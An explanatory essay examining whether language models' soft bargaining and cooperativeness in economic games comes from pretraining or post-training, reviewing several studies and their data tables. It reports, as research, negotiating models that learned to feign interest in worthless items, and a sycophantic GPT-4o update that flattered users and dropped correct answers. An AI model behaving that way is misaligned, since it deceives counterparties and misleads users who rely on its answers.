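Anthropic suspected that Claudius gave so much away because training after pretraining had taught it to be helpful. Another possible cause is pretraining itself. If people usually answer offers politely, a model that learns to predict their answers may learn to concede, even if nobody trains it to please people.

### From likely words to soft bargaining

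During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | the text before it)

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the token that comes next. Suppose that on a web page, a seller offers a bicycle for $60 and the buyer replies "Deal". Training on this page makes "Deal" slightly more probable after similar offers. The loss formula contains no payoffs, so the training effect is the same whether the bicycle was worth $100 or $20 to the buyer. The buyer's interests affect the model only through what the buyer wrote.

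When an experimenter later asks the model to play a buyer, it uses the same probabilities. If most people in similar passages accepted the offer, the model is likely to accept too. An instruction to maximise earnings can change the prediction, because the text that follows such instructions is often about people trying to earn more. But only later training, such as rewarding the model for its score, can replace the objective it was trained on.

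The choice also depends on decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into words. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70 per cent of comparable speakers accept an offer and the model has learned this exactly. If the procedure picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model accepts 70 per cent of the time. If it always takes the most likely token, the model accepts every time. Many systems use something in between, controlled by a setting called temperature (T), which changes each probability p to:

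p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the 70 per cent becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. So a model can be more agreeable than the people it learned from even if it learned nothing wrong.

Decoding exaggerates selfish majorities too. Only about 37 per cent of people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a model that learned this rate and always took the likelier option would never cooperate. Decoding alone therefore can't explain why several open models cooperated far more often than people when partners changed.

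Acceptance has another advantage in conversation. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) points out that there are fewer ways to agree than to make another offer. Suppose that 40 per cent of speakers reply "Deal" and the other 60 per cent divide equally among six counter-offers. "Deal" is then the most likely single reply, although most speakers refused. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises its probability from 40 to 73 per cent. This is a simplification, because models choose one token at a time. If all six counter-offers began with "How", that word would have a probability of 60 per cent and the model would probably start to haggle. The effect should also disappear in games where the model answers with a single letter, such as Affonso's prisoner's dilemma.

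### How agreeable is human writing?

The best-known evidence that language leans positive comes from ratings of single words. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including books, news, social media, subtitles and song lyrics. They took the 5,000 to 10,000 most common words from each and paid native speakers to rate how the words made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings per word and about five million in all. The median word scored above the neutral 5 in every body of text, and the rarer words were almost as positive as the more common ones.

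The finding by Dodds and colleagues is weak evidence about bargaining, because people can use pleasant words while refusing an offer, as in "Thanks, it's a lovely bike, but I can't pay that." Dodds and colleagues also caution that their finding doesn't mean all texts lean positive.

Research on everyday requests is more relevant. According to *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, people who know each other signal a need for immediate help about once every 2.3 minutes. Others comply seven times as often as they decline, among both relatives and non-relatives. But these are mostly small favours in spoken conversation, which are very different from paying a stranger $20 more for a bicycle.

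People may also say yes without wanting to. *Giving people the words to say no* reports two laboratory experiments in which people felt freer to decide about a request when they received specific wording for refusing it. It attributes this to unspoken scripts that normally push people to comply. A written record may leave out the reluctance behind a yes, so a model could learn the script without learning when people would rather not follow it.

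Collections of negotiations show how people behave when more is at stake. Lewis and colleagues gathered 5,808 conversations in which two people divided some objects, and 80.1 per cent ended in agreement. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) describes a collection of 6,682 conversations between people playing buyers and sellers on Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. Either side could quit, and the conversations lasted nine turns on average, which leaves room for several offers. People can therefore reach agreement often and still bargain hard, holding out for a good price before they settle.

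Developers usually filter web text before training on it, and some filters remove abusive pages, which should leave politer text. But a filter that removes insults will leave in courteous refusals, so its effect on bargaining is unclear. No one appears to have directly measured how often people accept offers, split the difference or retaliate in any major model's training text. The claim that the likely reply to an offer is conciliatory is plausible, but it is still an assumption.

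### Deal or No Deal?

Lewis and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, ran the cleanest early test of how imitating people affects a bargainer. In their game, two players divided five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the objects, which added up to 10 points for the whole set, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers paid people in the United States to play by text message and told them to try hard to get as many points as they could.

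The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict these conversations token by token. It wrote fluently but was "overly willing to compromise". They tried two remedies. The first was reinforcement learning. The model negotiated with a fixed copy of the original network, and training made messages that led to high scores more likely. The second was planning, in which the model drafted ten messages before each turn, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best expected score.

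The table shows how each version did against people who believed they were talking to another person. The last row comes from the original human conversations. Its score per deal is calculated assuming that failed negotiations count as zero, as they do for the models.

| Player | Own score | Human partner's score | Own score per deal | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
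| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 57.2% |
| Another person | 6.0 | 6.0 | about 7.5 | 80.1% |

The imitation model did worse than its human partners, but they didn't benefit from its softness. They averaged 5.8 points, slightly less than people earned from one another. The model was also a weak strategist, and many of the points it gave up were wasted. In about a third of its deals, a different division would have helped one side without hurting the other, compared with less than a quarter of deals between people.

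Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, it raised the score per deal only slightly and lowered the overall score because more negotiations failed. Planning helped more. The version with both remedies bargained hardest, in conversations that lasted 7.2 turns instead of 5.3, but people often preferred to score nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand. Such stubbornness had rarely lowered its score against the imitation model, so training did little to discourage it.

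The tougher versions also learned to feign interest in an object that was worthless to them, then "give it up" in return for something valuable. Lewis and colleagues note that people in the training conversations were generally honest, so a model imitating them was unlikely to produce deceptive messages, even though such messages could earn a high score.

This experiment shows that a model can become too willing to compromise just by learning to predict people. Nobody had trained this model to be a helpful assistant or rewarded it for pleasing a user. The result weakens the argument that soft bargaining must come from post-training.

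This result doesn't show that kindness in human writing causes the problem, because the conversations came from people competing for points. A likelier cause is that acceptances are short. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours common replies. The model may also have been too simple to work out what an offer was worth. It was trained only on these negotiations, and 76 per cent of its messages in games against itself appeared word for word in the training data. Today's systems are trained on far more text and can calculate and plan, so similar behaviour in them may have a different cause.

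Later experiments suggest that imitation doesn't always produce a soft bargainer. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) compares two models that learned the same game from human examples. The first imitated people word by word and was quick to concede. In one conversation, it asked for the books and the hat, was offered one book and a ball, and replied "ok". The second, which chose a type of move, such as a proposal or an agreement, before choosing the words, was harder to persuade.

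*DialoGraph* (2021), which used the Craigslist conversations, similarly reports that a model with an explicit representation of negotiating strategies held out longer than two simpler models. When a buyer offered $35 for a tyre kit listed at $40, the strategy model replied that it couldn't go that low and proposed $38.80 with delivery. These conversations are illustrative and don't measure the size of the difference, but they suggest that a model's bargaining depends on how it learns from human negotiations as well as on what the humans said.

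### The prompt brings out a character

A model trained on billions of pages has to predict many kinds of speaker, and inferring who is speaking can improve its predictions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that pretraining therefore teaches models to simulate personas, meaning the traits, values and style that stay the same across one person's writing. On this view, post-training assembles an assistant from fragments of many such personas, and the assistant inherits their values.

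*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the process to the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it chooses an object at the start, but a model can keep every object that fits the answers so far and never settle on one. In the same way, it can maintain a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation continues. For an offer, this means:

chance of accepting = Σ (weight of each character × that character's chance of accepting)

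Suppose, again with invented numbers, that obliging speakers accept an offer 90 per cent of the time and hard bargainers 20 per cent. If the prompt makes an obliging speaker 70 per cent likely, the model accepts 69 per cent of the time. If the prompt describes a ruthless trader and makes an obliging speaker only 10 per cent likely, the model accepts 27 per cent of the time. The model's own moves also count as evidence about the speaker. If the model refuses the first offer in the first case, the probability of an obliging speaker falls from 70 to about 23 per cent, and the chance that it accepts the next similar offer falls to 36 per cent. An early refusal could therefore make a model tougher for the rest of the negotiation, and an early concession could make it softer.

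Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested how much the described character matters. They gave three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 fifteen role descriptions, in five groups. The competitive group included a "ruthless equities trader" and the altruistic group a "selfless philanthropist". The neutral group contained "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and no description. The models played a dictator game and six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against simple fixed strategies.

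| Role description | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Neutral | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the models with neutral descriptions played much like those with cooperative ones, including in how they responded to their partner. Their odds of cooperating were about three times as high when a tit-for-tat partner began by cooperating as when it began by defecting. Phelps and Russell suggest that this conditional cooperation may be the default for GPT models, even though the models were told that the goal was to earn as much money as possible.

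In the dictator game, however, the neutral group gave 18 per cent, less than half as much as the cooperative group and less than people usually give. If a general tendency to be kind had caused the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, it should have appeared here too. The models may instead have learned that people return favours, which matters only when the other player can respond.

Phelps and Russell argue that a prompt can bring out any of a range of characters in a model, which has no character of its own. They believe the role descriptions worked because of what GPT-3.5 had learned about philanthropists and traders in pretraining. Their experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training, because OpenAI had already used human feedback to shape the model. One of the three neutral prompts also included an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the averages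 combine its results with those of the other two.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all Anthropic researchers, give post-training a larger role in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The model would have a default character with fairly stable traits, although users could still ask for others. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) likewise describes a helpful assistant as the default among a vast range of possible roles. For someone who deploys a model, a stable default has much the same effect as a fixed disposition.

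Marks and colleagues cite behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to train. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Such claims are much easier to explain as habits from human writing than as results of helpfulness training. An eagerness to please customers could have come from the same source, but post-training is harder to rule out in that case because it rewards helpful answers directly. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

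Models seem to form these internal representations of character very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity linked to four traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining in the open model OLMo-3. The paper doesn't identify which features of the text produced these patterns, so it doesn't establish that cooperative writing makes a model cooperative.

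### Human text also teaches hard bargaining

A model also has to predict people who put themselves first. Marks and colleagues gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David protects his own ambitions and writes a lukewarm reference. A general lean towards kindness would have made the opposite ending more likely, although one story can't show how often the model would produce either ending.

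Game-theory textbooks are an even more direct counterexample, because they explain why a selfish player should defect or free-ride. An experimenter's prompt, with numbered rounds and exact payoffs, often looks more like a textbook exercise than an everyday conversation. If the model continues the prompt with a textbook answer, learning from human text makes it less cooperative.

In an experiment that Phelps and Russell summarise, Lorè and Heydari described the same games as a meeting between chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, or a chat between friends seeking a compromise. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated at the highest possible rate in the version about friends and at the lowest possible rate in the other three. We would expect this from a model that imitates whichever people the prompt suggests, and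 it is hard to reconcile with a uniform habit of agreeableness.

However, the character account could be stretched to fit any result, since a generous model might be imitating friends and a selfish one an economist. To test the account, researchers would have to say in advance which kind of text a prompt resembles and how people behave in that text. A stronger test would train otherwise identical models on text with different proportions of compromise and hard bargaining, then have them play the same games before any post-training.

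## Does the tendency come from pretraining or from later training?

Pretraining several large models on different text would be expensive, but researchers can run a cheaper test on existing models. Some developers publish a base model along with checkpoints, which are copies saved at later stages of training. Researchers can test every checkpoint on the same game to see when generosity appears or disappears.

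If models learn agreeable habits from human text, a base model should already give and concede more than a purely self-interested player would. Post-training might then weaken the habit or leave it alone. If post-training creates the habit, base models shouldn't lean towards cooperation until developers train them on helpful demonstrations or on ratings. The character account allows for a mixture, in which a base model can imitate both generous and selfish people, and post-training determines which kind it usually imitates.

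A high cooperation rate in a base model isn't enough to decide between these explanations. A model that doesn't understand the rules and picks one of two labels at random will cooperate half the time. A model that always picks the first label will always cooperate if the cooperative option is listed first, and never if it is listed second. If a model understands what it is giving up, it should usually cooperate less when cooperating means giving up more.

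### Seven model families before and after post-training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 checkpoints from seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family had a base model, an SFT version and a version with further training, which the researchers call "aligned". The further training was DPO in four families, RLHF in two, and reinforcement learning on mathematics in DeepSeekMath.

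Groups of two to five copies of a checkpoint played 200 rounds. The researchers prompted the copies to maximise their long-run points and told them that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. In each round, each copy wrote a short rationale and then chose an action. The researchers varied the payoffs and let the copies see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

The table shows the results with forty visible rounds, averaged over the families and payoffs. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a sum, and both receive the lower of the two claims. The player who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the one who claimed more pays a penalty. Scores for this game run from 0 for the lowest allowed claim to 100 for the highest.

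| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common resource | Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Pay to benefit the other two players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for something everyone gets, when one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that pays only if enough others join | 87% | 76% | 78% |
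| Traveller's dilemma | Claim a high sum | 40 | 67 | 62 |

Base models also cooperated most in a seventh game, in which an investor trusts two others to return money. In the public goods game, base models contributed 57 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the payoffs, compared with 34 to 43 per cent for SFT models and 31 to 42 per cent for aligned models.

These averages seem to favour pretraining as the source, because cooperation is highest before any post-training and falls mostly during SFT. The exception is the traveller's dilemma, where the post-trained models cooperated more. In this game, two players do best together if both claim a high sum, although each could gain by slightly undercutting the other.

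The fall in contributions doesn't correct foolish generosity either. With three players and an MPCR of 0.4, the hardest setting in the experiment, grim trigger can sustain full contributions if the chance of another round is at least 0.75, and the prompt set it at 0.99. In both the public goods and donation games, the post-trained groups earned fewer points on average than the base models.

### A longer memory makes post-trained models less cooperative

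The gap between the stages also depends on how much of the past the players can see. For each stage, Liu and colleagues calculated:

H = cooperation rate with forty visible rounds − cooperation rate with two

Averaged over the six two-option games, H was −1.2 percentage points for base models, −8.1 for SFT models and −10.9 for aligned models. Some of the same researchers had earlier named this kind of fall the "memory curse". They have now found that post-training made it worse in six of the seven families.

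The extra fall after SFT averages 6.9 points across only seven families, with a standard deviation between families of 7.3, so a 95 per cent interval for the change runs from about −13.7 to −0.2 points. The further fall of 2.8 points from SFT to the aligned stage could easily be chance.

Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop as one possible cause. One copy keeps its money, the others see this and withdraw, and the first copy then sees them withdrawing. When the copies can see only two rounds, a lapse soon drops out of the record and the group has a chance to recover, but when they can see forty, they all keep seeing the lapse.

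A separate test supports the idea that models contribute less because they see the record of play. The researchers took saved records from public goods games and asked SFT and aligned models for a single decision, with the record either shown or hidden. When the prompt said another round was likely, both kinds of model contributed about 42 per cent of the time with the record shown. With it hidden, the SFT models contributed 58 per cent of the time and the aligned models 63 per cent. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may itself have affected the results. Even so, the post-trained models seem to contribute more readily before they see how their partners behave.

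Even when told that this was the final round and contributing could earn them nothing, the SFT and aligned models contributed about 35 per cent of the time with the record shown and about half the time without it. This is over-contribution by the equilibrium standard. A model that contributes rarely after 200 rounds may therefore have started out generous.

Post-training made models more responsive to the prospect of future play in the common-resource game. Researchers gave the models scripted histories and changed only the instructions about what came next. Saying that the game would probably continue raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 in SFT models and 25 in aligned models. In the public goods game, the same change had almost no effect on average.

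### Three base models produce the fall in contributions

The average is near one half because some of the seven models cooperate very often and others rarely, not because each cooperates half the time. The next table shows the results for each family, averaged over the four payoff settings, again with forty visible rounds. It gives the later model's name where it differs from the base model's.

| Base model | Public goods, base | Public goods, SFT | Public goods, aligned | Donation, base |
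|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 38% | 36% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 99% | 36% | 4% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 98% | 38% | 30% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | 48% | 54% | 89% | 48% |
| InternLM2 7B | 37% | 39% | 46% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B (Nemotron-Cascade) | 16% | 53% | 41% | 1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10% | 7% | 13% | 2% |

SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 contributed almost every time as base models and much less after post-training. In the other four families, the aligned model contributed more than its base model. The average for these four rose from 28 per cent at the base stage to 38 per cent after SFT and 47 per cent at the aligned stage, the opposite of the overall pattern.

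The base models that always contributed may not have been generous. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action more than 99 per cent of the time in all five symmetric two-option games in the table, whatever the payoffs. But in the traveller's dilemma it claimed close to the lowest possible sum, which is the least cooperative choice. A habit of picking the first option would explain both results better than generosity would, provided the cooperative action and the lowest claim were listed first.

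The base versions of DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 didn't make such extreme claims, but their contributions hardly changed with the payoffs either. In the common-resource game, DeepSeekMath's base model held back 98 per cent of the time when taking more was least tempting, 83 to 84 per cent in the two middle settings, and 98 per cent again when it was most tempting. Neither self-interest nor concern for the group explains that pattern. A more likely cause is the way the prompt presented the numbers or the options.

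InternLM2's base model stayed between 35 and 46 per cent in all five symmetric games, which could mean that it barely distinguished the two labels. Mistral's base model stayed close to 50 per cent in three of them, but it joined the assurance project 73 per cent of the time, so it wasn't choosing at random in every game.

Only the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 behaved as if they followed the incentives. They almost never donated, which always lowers the donor's score in that round, but they usually joined the assurance project, which earns a player a good score if enough others join. They volunteered less often as volunteering took away more points, with OLMo 3 falling from 83 to 30 per cent and Qwen3 from 98 to 82. These two are the newest base models tested, and they contributed least to the public good. If all human text pushed models towards generosity, the base models that seemed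 to understand the games best should not have been the least generous.

Still, the argument for pretraining doesn't depend entirely on the three extreme models. Without them, donations fall from 23 per cent at the base stage to 16 per cent after SFT and 13 per cent at the aligned stage, and restraint in the common-resource game falls from 45 to 27 and then 25 per cent. Post-training seems to reduce cooperation in those two games, though part of the reduction may come from better comprehension. A base model that responds only partly to the payoffs will cooperate fairly often by chance, and once SFT trains it to follow the rules, it may donate less because donating lowers its score.

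The same problem affects the memory result. A base model that picks the same option regardless of the payoffs is also unlikely to react to a longer record, and SmolLM2's base model didn't change at all. With forty rounds visible, cooperation fell by 7.6 points in InternLM2's base model and 6.0 in Qwen3's. Post-training made the fall larger for Qwen3 and smaller for InternLM2. The base models' average fall is therefore small partly because some of them barely responded to either the payoffs or the record.

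### Some later training raises cooperation

Comparing only three checkpoints also groups all training after SFT together. In a single public goods decision without any history, aligned models contributed 8.6 percentage points more than SFT models, as we would expect if training on human preferences made models more giving. But this difference did not appear in repeated play, and aligned models were slightly less generous than SFT models in single donation decisions.

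Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron-Cascade family through seven stages and averaged its cooperation in the five symmetric two-option games.

| Stage | One decision | Repeated play, forty visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3) | 55% | 46% |
| SFT | 40% | 45% |
| RLHF | 56% | 39% |
| Instruction-following training | 67% | 53% |
| Mathematics training | 66% | 54% |
| Programming training | 61% | 53% |
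| Software-engineering training | 62% | 52% |

Instruction-following training, which rewards a model for obeying explicit requirements about its answer, raised cooperation by 11 points in single decisions and almost 15 in repeated play. Later technical training reversed little of this gain. In repeated games, post-training appears to make this model less cooperative if it is tested just after RLHF, but more cooperative if it is tested after all the training is finished.

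These results come from one family of models, and nothing in the description of the instruction-following stage suggests that it rewarded kindness. Most commercial assistants are much larger and go through more post-training, so they may not develop in the same way. The experiment also didn't include bargaining over a price, so it can't explain why a seller gives up most of a surplus.

### Base models predict people better over many rounds

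Another test of inheritance is whether the base or post-trained version of a model better predicts how people behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families on 10,050 human decisions. The people had divided money, negotiated prices, decided whether to trust a seller's recommendations, or played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Their opponents were language models or strategies taken from one, though the experimenters didn't tell them this for certain.

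At each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. They then read off the probabilities of the permitted answers as the next token. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the prediction was:

predicted acceptance = p("accept") / [p("accept") + p("reject")]

The model whose predictions correlated better with the people's choices won the comparison. The researchers excluded a pair of models from a type of game if either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on the permitted answers, or if neither reached a correlation of 0.3. They also ran two tests that involved no long interaction, one with one-shot games and one with choices between lotteries.

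| Human decisions | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the four multi-round types, base models won 213 comparisons to 22. The researchers checked that the prompt format wasn't responsible. When both models received the same plain text, base models won about five times as often, and they did equally well when both received the chat format that only the aligned models had trained on. The 235 comparisons are not fully independent, because they reuse the same human decisions and many of the models are closely related.

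Interaction history seems to matter most. Aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round of the bargaining games, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues argue that base models retain more of how people behave once they have a history with someone, such as retaliating or returning a favour. They think training on ratings shifts a model towards behaviour that people approve of.

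They call this shift "normative", but the word covers two different standards. Raters may approve of fairness and cooperation, while the game-theoretic solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium than the base models' did, at 0.41 against 0.28 on average. Learning textbook answers would explain this result at least as well as learning to be nice.

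### Why a good predictor can still be a soft player

A model can predict people's choices well without being as generous as they are. Suppose people accept three offers 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time. One model predicts 10, 40 and 70 per cent, and another predicts 30, 60 and 90. Both sets of predictions correlate perfectly with the human rates, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. But if the models play the game by sampling from these probabilities, the second accepts each offer 20 percentage points more often than the first. We therefore can't tell from the 213 wins whether base models give more than people, less, or the same.

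In a prediction test, the model receives a record of what a real person did in earlier rounds, whereas when it plays for itself, its own early moves take the place of that record. A model that played the equilibrium perfectly would also be a poor predictor of people, who often depart from it.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a measure that does account for the level. They assembled Psych-201, which contains transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They scored each response with −log p, as in the pretraining loss, so a model that assigns too high a probability to acceptance does worse even if it ranks the offers correctly.

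Post-trained models were worse than their base models at predicting people in nearly every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so these gaps are slight, but they are growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

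Binz and colleagues found that overconfidence can't fully explain why post-trained models predict people's choices less well. Post-training may make models too sure of their answers, since people are more variable, but the models' single most likely answers also matched people's choices less well. Further training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model that researchers trained on the responses in an earlier version of the collection, predicted people better by an average of 0.28 in experiments it had not trained on.

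Most of Psych-201 covers topics other than sharing money, such as word recognition, memory, learning and choices under risk, and the largest losses came in reasoning and language tasks. The results make it plausible that models learn human habits in pretraining and that post-training alters them. They don't show whether post-training makes models more or less generous, since a model can become less human-like by giving too much or too little.

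### How approval could teach a model to give way

The argument for post-training begins with the fact that RLHF rewards approval. Shapira and colleagues use a standard formula for its effect on a model:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward is the score that the training system gives an answer, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model accepts an offer 60 per cent of the time, accepting earns one more unit of reward than refusing, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4, so the model then accepts about 92 per cent of the time. Both stages of training contribute to this result, because later training can turn a slight tendency learned from human text into a strong one.

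But the calculation depends on raters preferring acceptance. If they like a courteous refusal just as much, the probabilities don't change. Raters mostly judge answers to questions and requests, and seldom see a bargainer choose between $60 and $70, so any effect on bargaining would have to carry over from other situations.

Sycophancy is the best evidence that ratings can teach a habit of giving way. A sycophantic model flatters people and agrees with them even when they are wrong. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of case reports on misbehaving models, describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025. The updated model praised ordinary messages, endorsed false statements and abandoned correct answers under slight pressure. Jeong attributes this to training that put too much weight on users' immediate satisfaction. The collection also includes models that agreed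 with incorrect medical diagnoses, and it builds on studies of sycophancy by Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023).

An assistant that abandons a correct answer when a user objects might also lower its price when a buyer objects. In many experiments, the opponent's message appears where a user's request normally would. Such a habit would also be consistent with Claudius's discounts and with the house sellers who revealed their lowest price early.

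Training on approval explains the tendency less well when there is no conversation. Shah and colleagues' house sellers did about as badly when the two sides exchanged only numbers as when they chatted, although a model might treat a bare number as a request too. In a public goods game played with arbitrary labels, there is no obvious person to please. Lewis and colleagues' network bargained softly without any training on approval, so such training can't be the only cause.

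The differences between developers' models in Affonso's games also suggest that the tendency comes from post-training, but they don't establish the cause, because the models also differ in pretraining data and size.

### Early claims that RLHF makes models cooperative

Researchers have often attributed cooperation to RLHF without testing a base model. Araujo and Uhlig suspected that RLHF explained the generous offers models made in their ultimatum games. Jeong initially drew a similar conclusion from ten-match tests of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds and two copies of Claude Sonnet cooperated in all of them.

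Among the smaller models, Mistral 7B and LG's EXAONE 3.5 also cooperated in every round. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 71 per cent of its decisions, and its two copies both cooperated in only 53 per cent of rounds. Jeong concludes that cooperation doesn't simply increase with model size or the amount of RLHF, and that it probably has other sources as well.

These results can't establish whether the tendency comes from pretraining or from later training. If the small models were the usual chat versions, they too had been through post-training. Jeong acknowledges that isolating the contribution of RLHF would require comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model, and lists that comparison as planned work. One research group ran all the experiments, and no other group has replicated them.

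The cooperative models were not necessarily too generous either, although Jeong describes their play as strategically suboptimal. Each game had an 85 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and with these payoffs grim trigger can sustain cooperation once that chance reaches 50 per cent. Two grim-trigger players who keep cooperating earn 20 points each on average, while a player who defects against grim trigger from the start earns about 11.

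In another condition, Jeong told one Haiku agent to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other never to lose. Their cooperation fell from about 95 to 20 per cent, although neither instruction mentioned defecting. Whatever training produced the default, a few words overrode it, which fits a default character better than a fixed habit.

*Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* also suggests that models may acquire prosocial tendencies through instruction tuning. But in its role-play negotiations, models that weren't explicitly told to cooperate succeeded 50 to 80 per cent less often than models that were, and 50 to 60 per cent less often than people in earlier studies. Describing the negotiators as agreeable made little difference. Instruction tuning evidently didn't make these models reliable at reaching agreement, although a negotiation can fail because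 of either stubbornness or poor bargaining.

### What each study supports

| Study | Result | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, averages in repeated play | Base models cooperate most in six of seven games | Pretraining, weakly | Several base models hardly respond to payoffs |
| Liu and colleagues, public goods by family | Aligned models contribute more than base models in four of seven families | Post-training, in those families | Small models; the other three families fall sharply |
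| Liu and colleagues, single public goods decisions | Aligned models contribute 8.6 points more than SFT models | Some effect of preference training | The advantage disappears in repeated play |
| Shapira and colleagues | Base models predict people better over many rounds, and worse in one-shot games | Pretraining as the source of knowledge about human conduct | Correlation doesn't measure generosity |
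| Binz and colleagues | Post-training makes models slightly less human-like | Post-training changes inherited behaviour | Few of the tasks involve cooperation |
| Lewis and colleagues | A network that only imitated people compromised too readily | Imitation alone can be enough | One small, early model and a narrow game |
| Jeong | Most of the models tested cooperate by default | Neither explanation | No base models for comparison |
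| *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* | Models negotiate poorly unless told to cooperate | Evidence against a strong cooperative default | Failure may come from lack of skill |

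## What happens inside a model when it cooperates, and do the words matter?

A base model that always contributes may be responding to the payoffs, or it may favour one of the labels in the prompt. Researchers often can't tell which from its choices alone. With open models, whose developers publish the weights, they can also examine how a choice forms inside the model and try to change it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, did both for the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" push the model towards cooperation, and that this effect exists before post-training.

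### Three models that never defected

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested four post-trained open models: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt included the game's name, the action labels Cooperate and Defect, and the Nash equilibrium, which is mutual defection. It also included an instruction to "maximize your own cumulative payoff over many rounds". In the main condition, the model had to answer in one word.

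The three larger models cooperated in every round of all ten repetitions. Llama-3-8B cooperated in only about 2 per cent of rounds.

The researchers measured how far each pair was from equilibrium with a score called Nash distance. If the two players cooperate at rates a and b, the distance in this game is:

d = √(2a² + 2b²)

Two players who always defect score 0, and two who always cooperate score 2, the maximum. If both cooperate at the same rate, the score is twice that rate, so a score of 0.04 means they cooperated 2 per cent of the time.

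This score treats full cooperation as the worst possible failure, which is too harsh here. The models were told there would be many rounds but not how many, so they had no known last round to reason backwards from. Over 50 rounds, two copies that always cooperate earn 150 points each, while two that always defect earn 50 each. The larger models did well against copies of themselves, but it is less clear whether they cooperated because they had worked out the value of cooperating.

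### How a choice forms, layer by layer

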